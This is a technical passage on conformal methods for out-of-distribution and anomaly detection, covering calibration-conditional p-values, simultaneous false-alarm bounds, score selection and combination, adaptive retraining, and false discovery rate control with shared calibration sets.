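Tong and colleagues draw bands around the ROC curve to help users choose a level. The bands show an upper limit on one error and a range for the other. They hold separately at each point, so they don't fully protect a user who looks at the whole curve before choosing. Drawing them also requires examples of both classes.

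Bates and colleagues solve this by bounding the false-alarm rate at all thresholds simultaneously. Let U₍ᵢ₎ be the true false-alarm rate of a threshold at the i-th lowest calibration score. They find numbers b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, U₍ᵢ₎ ≤ bᵢ for every i. An input with an ordinary conformal p-value of i/(n + 1) has i − 1 calibration scores at or below its own, so it scores below the i-th lowest. The share of normal inputs that score at least as low is therefore at most U₍ᵢ₎, which is at most bᵢ. Replacing i/(n + 1) with bᵢ gives a calibration-conditional p-value.

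The numbers bᵢ depend only on n and δ, because uniform numbers behave the same way whatever score or data they came from. Bates and colleagues compare several ways to choose them:

- The DKWM form, named after Dvoretzky, Kiefer, Wolfowitz and Massart, adds the same margin everywhere: bᵢ = i/n + √(log(2/δ)/(2n)). This is wasteful for outlier detection, where only small p-values matter.
- The Simes form keeps the limits tight at low ranks and lets them become useless at high ones. With k = n/2, it sets 1 − bᵢ equal to the k-th root of δ times the product of (n + 1 − i − j)/(n − j) for j from 0 to k − 1.
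- The asymptotic form uses a margin that suits both small and moderate p-values, but its guarantee is only approximate unless n is large.
- The Monte Carlo form takes the smaller of the Simes limit and a version of the asymptotic one at each low rank. It simulates many sets of n uniform numbers to find how tight that version can be while the combined limits still hold with probability 1 − δ. This takes a few seconds for n up to 10,000.

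With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the Simes form raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.0377. The next table compares the rules at the same n and δ. Its last three columns are for a detector with a 5% level, and the miss rates again come from the Gaussian example.

| Rule | Lowest possible p-value | 0.025 becomes | Rank r | Average false-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, average guarantee | 0.001 | 0.025 | 50 | 5.0% | 11% |
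| Umbrella, one threshold | – | – | 41 | 4.1% | 13% |
| Simes, every threshold | 0.0046 | 0.0377 | 33 | 3.3% | 15% |
| DKWM, every threshold | 0.040 | 0.064 | 11 | 1.1% | 28% |

(Bates and colleagues write that the DKWM form raises the lowest p-value above 0.1 in this case, but their formula gives 0.040.)

With the Simes form, moving from one threshold to every threshold loses about as much power as moving from the average guarantee to the umbrella. The DKWM form gives the same kind of guarantee but misses nearly twice as many anomalies. However large the calibration set, a 5% test with Simes p-values behaves like an ordinary conformal test at 3.75% or less, so the loss of power never disappears. The Monte Carlo form approaches 5% as the set grows and is never stricter than Simes at low ranks, so it is usually the better choice.

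The same numbers give a limit on the false-alarm rate at any threshold. If i of the n calibration scores are at or below a threshold, its true false-alarm rate is at most bᵢ₊₁. With 24 of 1,000 scores at or below the threshold, the Simes limit is b₂₅, or about 3.8%. The 1 − δ probability covers all thresholds at once, so the user can choose one after seeing the limits. In simulated data with Isolation Forest scores, Bates and colleagues found that flagging every score below −0.5 would keep the false-alarm rate under 2.5%.

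Calibration-conditional p-values are also safer to combine than ordinary conformal p-values. To check whether a batch of inputs contains any anomalies, an operator can use Fisher's combination test, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values and raises an alarm if the total is extreme. The test assumes independent p-values, but the ordinary ones share one calibration set, so an unrepresentative set shifts them all in the same direction.

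Bates and colleagues calculate that, for large samples, a test meant to raise false alarms on 5% of normal batches raises them on 20.5% on average when the batch is three times the size of the calibration set. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is at least 71.7%. With calibration-conditional p-values, the test remained valid in all their simulations.

They provide a Python package for these corrections. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) sets simultaneous limits, one at every threshold, on the share of flagged inputs that are in fact normal.

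### Corrected benchmark results

AUROC depends on the false-alarm rate at every threshold, so a cautious estimate needs limits that hold at every threshold. Novello and colleagues replaced each measured false-alarm rate on the ROC curve with its Monte Carlo limit and recalculated the area, which they call conformal AUROC. They applied it to 18 detectors from the OpenOOD benchmark with δ = 0.01, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet as normal data.

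The correction lowered AUROC by 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and fairly similar images as OOD, AUROC fell from 90.7% to 89.7% for nearest-neighbour distance and from 87.7% to 86.6% for maximum softmax probability. On ADBench, a benchmark for general anomaly detection, the corrections at δ = 0.05 were larger and varied more, because many of its datasets have far fewer test examples.

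Novello and colleagues consider one or two points significant because new methods often lead the benchmark by a fraction of a point. But the correction lowers all the scores by similar amounts and leaves their order almost unchanged, so it can't show whether a small lead is real. That would require comparing the methods directly on the same images. The correction also covers only false alarms, so the true power could still be lower than the value measured on a limited sample of OOD images.

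Their stronger argument is about certification. A regulator deciding whether to approve a detector needs an estimate that is unlikely to be too optimistic, even if it is less accurate on average. For that purpose, giving up a point or two of AUROC for 99% confidence about the false-alarm rates seems a reasonable trade.

### Choosing between the guarantees

The average guarantee is the right one for someone whose results are averaged over many calibration sets. A supplier that calibrates separate detectors for 500 hospitals, each on 99 scans from that hospital, can expect a false-alarm rate of about 5% across all of them if the hospitals process similar numbers of scans. The guarantee also suits a team that recalibrates every week with fresh, independent data, because the effects of good and bad calibration sets average out over time.

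But each of those 500 hospitals has only one detector, and about 25 of them would have a false-alarm rate above 9%. A hospital that has staffed its review team for 5% would do better with a calibration-conditional guarantee, as would anyone who must answer for a limit in a contract or a safety case. If the level is fixed in advance, the umbrella algorithm gives this guarantee with the smallest loss of power. If the operator wants to adjust the threshold later or combine p-values, the Monte Carlo form is worth the additional loss of power.

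Lowering the threshold misses more anomalies when normal and OOD scores overlap heavily, so the loss of power depends on the score as well as on the calibration set. In experiments by Bates and colleagues on limiting the share of wrong flags, for example, the correction removed almost no power on some datasets and most of it on others.

With several thousand calibration inputs, the stronger guarantee is usually worth having because it adds few misses. With fewer than a few hundred, the decision should depend on which error does more harm. In the medical examples where a miss is worse than a false alarm, it would make more sense to keep the conformal threshold and tell the staff what false-alarm rate to expect than to double the misses to be surer about false alarms. For 99 calibration inputs, the Beta law predicts a rate between 2% and 9%. Telling the staff this range does not reduce detection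 power, and it lets them plan for the higher rates.

Neither guarantee applies to each group of normal inputs separately. If a tenth of a hospital's scans are of children, a detector with a true false-alarm rate of exactly 5% could flag half of the children's scans and none of the adults'. A larger calibration set or a smaller δ wouldn't reveal this. The hospital would have to measure false alarms among children or calibrate a separate threshold for them. At α = δ = 0.05, a separate threshold would take at least 59 normal scans of children.

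## Whether the score can be learned, chosen or combined without losing the guarantee

The conformal guarantee holds for any score, so one team can design the score and another can set the threshold, but only if the score is final before anyone uses the calibration data. Developers often compare, tune or combine scores, or retrain them when new anomalies turn up, and any of these steps can let the calibration data influence the score.

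### Choosing the best of ten scores

Suppose a developer has ten scores, 99 normal calibration inputs and a large collection of known anomalies. The developer sets a 5% conformal threshold for each score and keeps the detector that catches the most anomalies. Each of the ten detectors has a false-alarm rate of 5% on average, but the rate of the selected detector tends to be higher.

The cause is chance error in the thresholds, whose spread follows the Beta law. A detector whose threshold is too high by chance raises more false alarms but also catches more anomalies, which makes it more likely to be chosen. If the ten scores are equally good and their threshold errors are independent, the chosen detector is the one with the highest false-alarm rate.

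| Calibration inputs | Average false-alarm rate, one score fixed in advance | Average false-alarm rate, best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| 999 | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| 9,999 | 5.0% | 5.3% |

These figures are close to the worst case. Scores from the same network often rank inputs similarly, so their thresholds err in the same direction, and a score that is much better than the rest will be chosen regardless of chance. The developer can't measure the bias on the calibration set, though, because each of the ten detectors flags exactly four of the 99 calibration inputs.

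Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026, *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*) credit Magnani and colleagues (2023) with showing that using the calibration inputs to choose the score breaks exchangeability. The choice depends on the calibration inputs but not on the new ones, so swapping inputs between the two groups could change which score is chosen. The same applies to smaller choices, such as the number of neighbours in a nearest-neighbour score or the network layer that supplies the features.

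The simplest fix is to split the data again. With 999 normal inputs, the developer could use 500 to choose the score and 499 to set the threshold. The chosen score's false-alarm rate is then 5% on average, because the score is fixed before the second group is used. The smaller calibration set makes the rate less predictable, with a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage points instead of 0.7.

Another repair is to keep all the data in one set and correct for the number of candidates. The umbrella algorithm ensures that a threshold breaks its limit with probability at most δ, so the developer can run it on each of the ten scores with δ/10 instead. All ten thresholds then stay within their limits with probability at least 1 − δ, and the developer can pick any of them for any reason. With 1,000 calibration inputs and α = δ = 0.05, the correction lowers the threshold from the 39th smallest calibration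 score to the 33rd. In the Gaussian example, this raises misses from 13% to 15%, and a hundred candidates would raise them only to about 16%.

Dividing α by ten instead would also work and would preserve the average guarantee. But each detector could then flag only 0.5% of normal inputs, and misses in the Gaussian example would rise to 38%. With a large calibration set, dividing δ adds far fewer misses.

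### Training that treats calibration and new inputs alike

Neither repair lets the score learn from the new inputs, which may contain the anomalies the detector has to find. *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2022) showed how a score can learn from these inputs without labels. Its method, AdaDetect, works on a batch of new inputs. It divides the normal data into a training set A and a calibration set, then pools the calibration inputs with the new inputs in a collection B.

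The score s(x; A, B) may depend on everything in both collections, but it must satisfy one condition. For every reordering π of the inputs in B,

s(x; A, π(B)) = s(x; A, B).

In other words, training may use the calibration inputs and the new inputs but may not use the information about which is which.

The rank argument still holds under this condition. Suppose we swap a normal new input with a calibration input. If the normal inputs in B are exchangeable given the anomalies, the swapped data are as likely as the original data. B still has the same members, so training produces the same score function and the two inputs swap scores. The new input's score is therefore equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores and itself. Vejling, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition*, use this result to check data from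 outside suppliers.

A nearest-neighbour score violates the symmetry condition if it stores the calibration inputs as reference examples but not the new inputs. If the developer stored the new inputs too, every input would be at distance zero from itself, so all the scores would tie and every p-value would be 1. The detector would meet its false-alarm limit but flag nothing, so symmetry preserves validity but does not give the detector any power to identify out-of-distribution inputs.

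Marandon and colleagues get power by training a classifier to tell A from B. Normal inputs occur in both, so the classifier can't reliably tell which one they came from, but a good classifier learns to recognise anomalies because they occur only in B. The estimated probability that an input belongs to A can serve as the score, with higher values meaning more normal.

The calibration inputs dilute the anomalies in B but don't spoil the ideal ranking. Let ρ be the share of B that is anomalous. The density of B divided by the density of normal data is

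(1 − ρ) + ρ × p_out(x)/p_in(x),

which rises with the likelihood ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x). A perfect classifier would therefore rank inputs exactly as the likelihood ratio does, which is the best possible ranking. Dilution does make the classifier's task harder. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 1,000 new inputs, of which 100 are anomalous, ρ is 5%. An input that is 100 times as likely under the OOD distribution as under the normal one is then only about six times as likely in B as in A.

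Marandon and colleagues prove a limit on the share of flags that are wrong, and the limit holds however badly the classifier performs. BONuS, an earlier method by Yang and others, also learns from the new inputs, but it works only if the distribution of normal inputs is known.

Symmetric training requires the developer to collect a batch of new inputs before testing any of them, and to retrain the score for every batch. A score trained on Monday's batch isn't safe to use on Tuesday's with the same calibration inputs, because Tuesday's inputs weren't used in the training. An overfitted classifier might recognize the calibration inputs as members of B and score them as less normal than Tuesday's normal inputs. The threshold would then be too low, and the detector would miss more anomalies. The Beta law for a particular detector's false-alarm rate doesn't apply to symmetric training either,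 because it assumes that the score doesn't depend on the calibration set.

### Side information and the choice of classifier

Sometimes a developer has good reason to treat new inputs differently from one another. For example, attacks on a computer network may cluster at certain hours, so an odd connection during those hours deserves more suspicion than the same connection at a quieter time. Treating new inputs differently breaks the symmetry between them and the calibration inputs. In May 2026, Sun and colleagues replaced the symmetry requirement with a weaker condition that applies to pairs.

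They pair each new input with a separate normal input, which they call its mirror. The condition is that if the new input is normal, swapping it with its mirror leaves the joint distribution of all the scores unchanged. The method has three steps:

1. It calculates a conformal p-value for each new input and each mirror from the same calibration set.
2. It divides both p-values in a pair by the same weight, which is larger where anomalies seem more common. It can learn the weights from the data, as long as swapping any new input with its mirror would leave them unchanged.
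3. It flags a new input if its weighted p-value is below a cut-off and also below its mirror's. To choose the cut-off, it counts the mirrors that would win in the same way, which estimates how many of the flagged inputs are normal.

If 200 new inputs beat their mirrors below some cut-off and nine mirrors beat their partners, the estimated share of wrong flags is (1 + 9)/200, or 5%. Because of the added 1, the estimate is 1 divided by the number of flags even when no mirrors win. At a 5% limit, the method must therefore flag at least 20 inputs or none, so it can't flag anything in a batch of fewer than 20.

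The same idea lets the method choose between classifiers. The candidates can include one-class classifiers trained on normal data, binary classifiers trained on both normal data and labelled anomalies, and classifiers like AdaDetect's, which are trained to distinguish normal data from an unlabelled mixture. Counting how many inputs each classifier flags, which is the natural way to choose between them, reveals which member of each pair is new.

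Sun and colleagues therefore count flags using substitute scores. If a first screening suggests that a pair contains an anomaly, they treat the member with the lower weighted p-value as the new input. For every other pair, they toss a coin to decide which member to treat as the new input. They select the classifier with the most flags on these substitute scores, then run the method again with that classifier's real scores. Swapping a normal input with its mirror doesn't change any classifier's chance of being selected, so they can prove that the limit on wrong flags still holds after the selection.

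In their simulations, 3,000 new inputs contained anomalies clustered in four stretches. A classifier based on smoothed density estimates did best with five features, and a one-class support vector machine did best with 200. The selection step chose the best classifier in each setting, and wrong flags stayed below the 5% limit.

An earlier method used labelled anomalies to set its weights, which was less reliable. When half of these anomalies came from a different distribution than those in the batch, the method lost power as the difference grew and eventually did worse than a method with no weights.

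Sun and colleagues also tested their method on network traffic with 1,000 attacks among 8,000 to 26,000 harmless records, using the hour of day as side information. It found more attacks than AdaDetect with the same type of classifier, especially when attacks were rare. The selection step always chose that type of classifier for the network data, but its choice varied from one sample to the next on a dataset of page layouts.

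The method needs one mirror per new input, so it uses a lot of normal data. In the traffic test, a batch of 27,000 inputs required 27,000 of the 30,000 normal records as mirrors, which left 1,500 each for training and calibration. The proof also assumes that what a normal input looks like does not depend on the side information. If normal traffic differs between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m., a 9 a.m. record and a 3 p.m. mirror are not exchangeable.

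### Retraining the score on labelled anomalies

When experts label anomalies while a system runs, those labels can improve the score as well as the threshold. The fixed-score method of Vishwakarma and colleagues uses them only for the threshold, so a poor score stays poor. Yamada and colleagues extended that method to do both, and call the result ASAT, for adaptive scoring and thresholding. It keeps the same flags, spot checks and weights, and adds four steps:

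1. Once experts have found enough new anomalies, the system trains a new score on all the anomalies found so far and a fixed set of normal inputs.
2. Training maximises the share of normal inputs accepted minus 1.5 times the estimated miss rate, with smooth curves in place of the yes-or-no decisions so that ordinary gradient methods work.
3. The system discards the threshold that came out of training, since nothing forced it to respect the limit on misses. It sets a new one with a margin for sampling error, as in the fixed-score method.
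4. It adopts the new score only if this score accepts clearly more of the fixed normal inputs than the old one does.

The third step matters in practice. Yamada and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier of the same size on the labelled data and used its decisions directly. It learned to separate normal from OOD images but missed more than the allowed 5% of anomalies.

#### What the theorem covers

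Reusing the labelled anomalies creates a risk like the one in the best-of-ten contest. A network trained on particular anomalies may give them lower scores than new anomalies of the same kind. As an extreme case, suppose it detects all 10,000 anomalies it trained on but misses 10% of new ones. After another 10,000 arrive, the miss rate measured over all 20,000 would be 5%, half the true rate for new ones.

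The theorem avoids this problem by covering a different version of ASAT, which Yamada and colleagues call calibration-safe. That version estimates misses for a new score only from inputs that arrived after its training. Meanwhile, the old score stays in use with its own threshold, and the new one takes over only when it has a usable threshold. This amounts to a data split in time. It also needs a correction for the number of scores, because each new score brings another chance of failure. The margin is

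√( (3c/N) × [2 log log(3cN/2) + 2 log(4UL/δ)] ),

where N is the weighted number of anomalies found since training, U is the number of scores so far, L is the number of candidate thresholds, and c allows for the spot-check weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, the miss rate then stays within α after a start-up period, provided that the data don't change.

This margin requires even more anomalies than the one for a fixed score. With 1,000 candidate thresholds, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.2, the first score would need about 29,500 anomalies before it could accept anything, compared with 17,450 for the fixed-score method. Collecting that many would take about 147,000 inputs if one in five is OOD. The twentieth score would need at least 36,700 anomalies collected after its own training.

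#### The experiments with unchanging data

The experiments used a practical version of the method instead of the safe one. It estimated misses from all past anomalies, including those in the training data, and used each new score immediately. It also replaced the margin above with a much smaller one that had tuned constants and did not account for the number of thresholds or scores. Yamada and colleagues state that the results are evidence for the practical version and not a test of the theorem.

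In the main experiments, the normal images came from CIFAR-10, and one input in five was OOD. The OOD images came from CIFAR-100, either alone or mixed with two other collections. The detector started with either the energy score or nearest-neighbour distance, and the limit on misses was 5%. ASAT replaced the starting score with a small two-layer network that took features from the original classifier as input. It retrained this network after every 100 new anomalies at first and every 1,000 later.

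Yamada and colleagues ran each of the four combinations five times. The usual 95% rule produced very high miss rates. Both ASAT and the fixed-score method kept misses below 5% throughout. ASAT accepted fewer normal images at first because its margin was wider, but it soon overtook the fixed-score method. When both started from the energy score, ASAT accepted over 40% more normal images by the end. It came close to matching a network trained in advance on independent samples of normal and OOD images.

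The size of that gain depends as much on the energy score as on ASAT. The new network learns from the features and doesn't build on the starting score, so ASAT should perform about equally well whichever score it starts from, and a weaker starting score leaves more room for improvement.

Yamada and colleagues do not explain why reusing the training data to set the threshold did so little harm. The network was small and learned from thousands of labelled anomalies, so it may have memorised little. The result could differ with a larger network or a rarer kind of anomaly. If a system must meet a firm limit on misses, it would be safer to use some of the newly labelled anomalies only for setting the threshold.

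### Three gates are looser than one

Combining scores is attractive because different scores catch different anomalies, but the guarantees for separate thresholds don't carry over to the combination. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (Ali, 2026) gives an example from systems that tell people how to reverse an unfavourable decision, such as a refused loan. To screen out unrealistic advice, Ali requires each suggestion to pass three anomaly detectors (Isolation Forest, local outlier factor and nearest-neighbour distance), each with a 5% threshold.

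If three detectors each have a 5% false-alarm rate and any one of them can flag an input, their combined false-alarm rate is 5% when all three err on the same inputs, 14.3% when they err independently, and 15% when no two err on the same input. Ali states that each threshold limits only its own detector's false alarms and that the three have no joint guarantee.

On real records with favourable outcomes from Adult, a dataset about income, the three detectors flagged 7.1%, 4.4% and 6.4%. The combined rate is therefore between 7.1% and 17.9%, depending on how much the flags overlap. An easy fix is to give each detector a third of the 5%, which requires at least 59 calibration inputs.

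### Combining p-values by multiple testing

Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, developed a rule that combines any number of scores, however strongly they depend on each other. They argue against adding the scores up. Suppose two scores are independent standard Gaussians for normal inputs, and an anomaly lowers one by a standard deviation and raises the other by the same amount. The two shifts cancel in the sum, so testing the sum at a 5% false-alarm rate catches only 5% of such anomalies. Testing the scores separately and combining the results catches about 17%. If the anomaly lowers both scores, however, testing the sum catches about 41%, compared with about 32% for the separate tests.

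Their rule calculates a conformal p-value for each of K scores from one calibration set and sorts them from lowest to highest. It flags the input if, for any i, the i-th lowest p-value is at most

αi / (K × (1 + ε) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)).

The sum of fractions allows for any dependence between the scores, and the factor 1 + ε allows for an unlucky calibration set. If the set is large enough, the detector calibrated on it has a false-alarm rate of at most α with probability 1 − δ.

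Allowing for dependence makes the rule of Magesh and colleagues conservative. With eleven scores, the sum of fractions is about 3.02, so if the scores were independent, a 10% limit would give a false-alarm rate of only about 3.3%, and the factor 1 + ε would lower it further. Dividing α equally among the scores is also safe under any dependence, and it is often less conservative. If the factor 1 + ε is left out of both rules, equal division flags an input when any p-value is below 0.91%. The rule of Magesh and colleagues flags an input that equal division would accept only if at least four of the eleven p-values are low.

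The calibration set must also be large. For eleven scores with α = 10%, δ = 5% and ε = 1, the condition in the proof requires about 12,000 normal inputs, but the experiments used 5,000. A larger ε reduces the number needed but makes the rule stricter.

Magesh and colleagues tested the rule on two networks, with CIFAR-10 or house numbers as normal data and four OOD datasets for each. They combined Mahalanobis distances from several layers, a measure of unusual correlations between features (the Gram score) and the energy score. The results for CIFAR-10 at a 10% false-alarm rate show the main benefit, which is consistency:

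| Method | Anomalies caught, ResNet34 | Anomalies caught, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 83–91% | 83–93% |
| Gram score | 92–96% | 80–90% |
| Energy score | 73–81% | 42–97% |
| All scores combined | 97–98% | 95–98% |

Each range covers the four OOD datasets. With DenseNet, the energy score detected 97% of the scene photographs in LSUN but 42% of the house numbers. A developer who doesn't know which anomalies to expect has good reason to prefer the combination, even though a single score occasionally matches it.

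### Combining first and calibrating afterwards

The alternative is to merge the scores into one number and set a single threshold for it on fresh normal data. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) does this, first putting the scores on a common scale. For each score, it finds the share of training inputs that score no higher than the new input and converts that share to the matching point z on a standard Gaussian. A z of −2 means that about 2% of the training inputs score as low as the new input.

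They then compare two hypotheses. For a normal input, the z-values are independent standard Gaussians. For an anomaly, every z-value has a mean of −ε or lower, where ε is a small constant that they set to 0.25. The means are otherwise unknown, so the method uses the values that fit the input best, in what statisticians call a generalised likelihood ratio test. The combined score is the sum of one term for each z-value:

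- −z²/2 if z is below −ε
- εz + ε²/2 otherwise

A z-value of −3 contributes −4.5 and a z-value of +3 only about +0.8, so one very normal score can't cancel out one very abnormal score the way it would in a plain sum.

Reehorst and Schniter acknowledge that the independence assumption is false for scores from the same network. But the assumption affects only how well the combined score ranks inputs, because they set the threshold on separate normal data with a rule equivalent to the umbrella algorithm, which doesn't need to account for dependence between scores. Their attempt to model the correlations made the ranking worse, lowering average AUROC from 96.8% to 93.1% with CIFAR-10 as normal data.

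They compared their test with older ways of combining p-values. Stouffer's method adds up evidence from every score, as Fisher's does, but uses the z-values. Bonferroni's method uses only the lowest p-value. Simes's method divides the i-th lowest p-value by i and takes the smallest result, which gives the same ranking as the rule of Magesh and colleagues. The table shows the average share of anomalies each method caught when combining the same 24 scores.

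| Method | CIFAR-10 against other datasets, 5% false alarms | House numbers against other datasets, 5% false alarms | One CIFAR-10 class left out as OOD, 25% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised likelihood ratio | 86.2% | 97.8% | 75.2% |
| Fisher | 86.2% | 97.8% | 73.3% |
| Stouffer | 86.3% | 97.6% | 73.7% |
| Simes | 80.1% | 95.2% | 74.3% |
| Bonferroni | 79.2% | 94.9% | 73.3% |

The new test has little advantage over Fisher's and Stouffer's methods, which are much older and simpler. The larger gap is between methods that add up evidence from all the scores and methods that rely mainly on the lowest p-values. These comparisons set each threshold on the test images themselves, so they show which method ranks inputs best but don't test the false-alarm guarantee.

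If a developer has enough normal data for both steps, combining the scores first and calibrating afterwards seems better. The false-alarm rate can then come close to the limit instead of staying far below it, and the developer can use any formula that is fixed before calibration. The rule of Magesh and colleagues is useful when there is only enough data for one calibration set.

Neither approach gives the developer a way to choose which scores to include. Reehorst and Schniter compared their 24 scores with a smaller set of four. When CIFAR-10 was the normal data and the OOD images came from other datasets, the larger set caught 86.2% of them at a 5% false-alarm rate, and the smaller set caught 82.6%. When the OOD images came from a left-out CIFAR-10 class, the larger set caught 75.2% at a 25% false-alarm rate and the smaller set caught 80.3%, because most of the added scores were poor at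 recognising that class. A developer with only normal data couldn't have known in advance which set would do better.

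## Whether to limit false alarms or the share of flags that are wrong

A 5% limit on false alarms doesn't limit the share of flags that are wrong, because that share also depends on how rare anomalies are. Suppose 10 of 10,000 inputs are anomalous. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate flags about 500 of the 9,990 normal inputs. Even if it catches all 10 anomalies, about 98% of its flags are wrong, and staff must investigate about 51 inputs for each anomaly they find.

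A stronger guarantee on the same false-alarm rate wouldn't help, because the detector in this example already meets its limit exactly. Lowering the rate to 0.1% helps somewhat, since only about ten normal inputs are then flagged. But in the running Gaussian example, the detector catches only four of the ten anomalies at that rate, so about 71% of its flags are still wrong.

Benjamini and Hochberg proposed a different target in 1995, the false discovery rate (FDR). If a detector flags R inputs and V of them are normal, the false discovery proportion is V/R, or zero if it flags nothing. The FDR is the expected value of this proportion. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe the FDR as the share of investigation effort that is wasted. A bank that reviews suspicious transactions and calls the customers may care more about that share than about the false-alarm rate.

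### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Benjamini and Hochberg also gave a procedure for keeping the FDR within a limit α. For a batch of m inputs, it finds the largest k for which the k-th lowest p-value is at most αk/m, then flags the k inputs with the lowest p-values.

The table shows the procedure applied at α = 20% to ten conformal p-values computed from 99 calibration inputs. The last column uses a correction explained below.

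| Rank k | P-value | Limit, 0.02k | Limit with Storey's correction, 0.025k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.150 |
| 7 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.175 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.200 |
| 9 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.225 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.250 |

The fourth p-value is the last one within its limit, so the procedure flags four inputs. The third p-value exceeds its limit, but the procedure still flags that input because the fourth passes.

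The limits come from an estimate of the share of flags that are wrong. If all ten inputs were normal, about 10 × 0.08 = 0.8 of them would have a p-value of 0.08 or less. Four inputs do, so the estimated share of wrong flags is 0.8/4, or 20%. The procedure uses the loosest threshold at which this estimate is at most α.

Treating every input as normal makes the estimate too high, and the actual FDR is at most α times the share of inputs that are normal. Storey's correction recovers some of the difference by estimating that share. Anomalies tend to have low p-values, so the inputs above a cut-off λ are mostly normal. The estimate is

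(1 + number of p-values above λ) / (m(1 − λ)).

With λ = 0.5, three p-values in the table are above the cut-off and the estimate is 4/5. The procedure can then run at 0.2/0.8 = 25%, and it also flags the fifth input.

### A threshold that depends on the batch

The Benjamini-Hochberg threshold becomes stricter when anomalies are rarer. The next table shows by how much, using the Gaussian example with a very large batch, unlimited calibration data and an FDR limit of 10%. A threshold set for a fixed 5% false-alarm rate misses 11% of anomalies in every row.

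| Share of inputs that are OOD | Wrong flags at a fixed 5% false-alarm rate | False-alarm rate under Benjamini-Hochberg | Miss rate under Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 1.7% | 23% |
| 2.5% | 69% | 0.12% | 56% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 0.0009% | 92% |

When one input in 1,000 is anomalous and the threshold is set so that nine flags in ten are right, the detector misses 92% of anomalies, although its score has an AUROC of 98%. So even a good score may miss most anomalies at a low FDR when anomalies are very rare.

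The threshold also depends on what else is in the batch. Suppose 90 of 1,000 scans are blank because of a faulty scanner, and the rest are normal. At a 10% limit, the procedure flags the 90 blank images and about nine normal scans. About 9% of the flags are wrong, but these include every flag on a readable scan. An operator who cares about one kind of anomaly should remove other obvious anomalies before running the procedure.

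### Why a shared calibration set matters

The original proof of the procedure assumes independent p-values, but conformal p-values computed from the same calibration set tend to rise and fall together. Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between the p-values of two normal inputs is exactly 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration inputs. This correlation stays the same if both p-values go through the same transformation, such as a logarithm.

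Bates and colleagues prove that this dependence is a harmless kind called positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS). Roughly, if one normal input has a higher p-value, high p-values for the other inputs are no less likely. The proof requires the normal inputs to be independent of one another and of the calibration data.

*Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) gives a short argument for why the procedure still works. When R inputs are flagged, each wrong flag adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion, so a wrong flag raises the proportion most when there are few other flags. Under positive dependence, a low p-value for a normal input tends to come with low p-values elsewhere, which means more flags and a smaller 1/R. Each normal input therefore adds at most α/m to the FDR, where m is the number of inputs tested, so the FDR is at most α times the share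 of inputs that are normal.

*Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) notes that the procedure has no such general guarantee without positive dependence. A version that is valid under any dependence divides α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 7.5 for 1,000 inputs. The result of Bates and colleagues makes this stricter level unnecessary. They also prove that Storey's correction keeps the guarantee with conformal p-values, although it can fail with other positively dependent p-values.

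Some modified conformal p-values lose this property. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) adapts its p-values to the region around each input, so it has to replace the plain procedure with a more elaborate one. Reweighting the calibration inputs can also remove the property, but the FDR may exceed its limit only slightly. In an example from *Almost Controlled* (2026) with a 10% limit, the FDR is about 10% + 18.8%/√n for n calibration inputs, or 10.6% when n is 1,000.

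### Why Fisher's test fails

The shared calibration set harms Fisher's combination test much more, raising its average error from 5% to 20.5% when a batch is three times the size of that set.

Even a correlation as small as 1/(n + 2) matters in Fisher's test, because the test adds up the logarithms of all m p-values and every pair of p-values is correlated. The variance of the sum is therefore about 1 + m/n times its value under independence. With m = 3n, the variance is four times as large, so the standard deviation doubles. A cut-off meant to lie 1.645 standard deviations above the mean then lies only 0.82 standard deviations above it, and a Gaussian variable exceeds that point 20.5% of the time. As the batch grows further, the average error approaches 50%.

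Bates and colleagues correct the test by dividing the statistic's distance from its expected value by √(1 + m/n). This restores the 5% error on average across calibration sets, but not for each one. The correction hardly changes the average error for small batches. With a batch of ten inputs and 1,000 calibration inputs, the average error is about 5.1% without it.

### The smallest possible p-value

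A conformal p-value can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), and this minimum matters much more in a large batch than for a single input. To flag k of m inputs, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs k p-values of at most αk/m. As Deng and Fu point out, it therefore flags either at least m/(α(n + 1)) inputs or none.

For a batch of 1,000 inputs and an FDR limit of 10%, the minimum is:

| Calibration inputs | Smallest possible p-value | Fewest inputs the procedure can flag |
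|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 1 |

Finding a single anomaly among 1,000 inputs therefore takes at least 9,999 calibration inputs, however strange the anomaly is. With 999 calibration inputs, the procedure would flag nothing unless nine other inputs also scored below the whole calibration set. Even 9,999 may not be enough, because the anomaly must score below all of them. In the Gaussian example, it does so less than one time in five.

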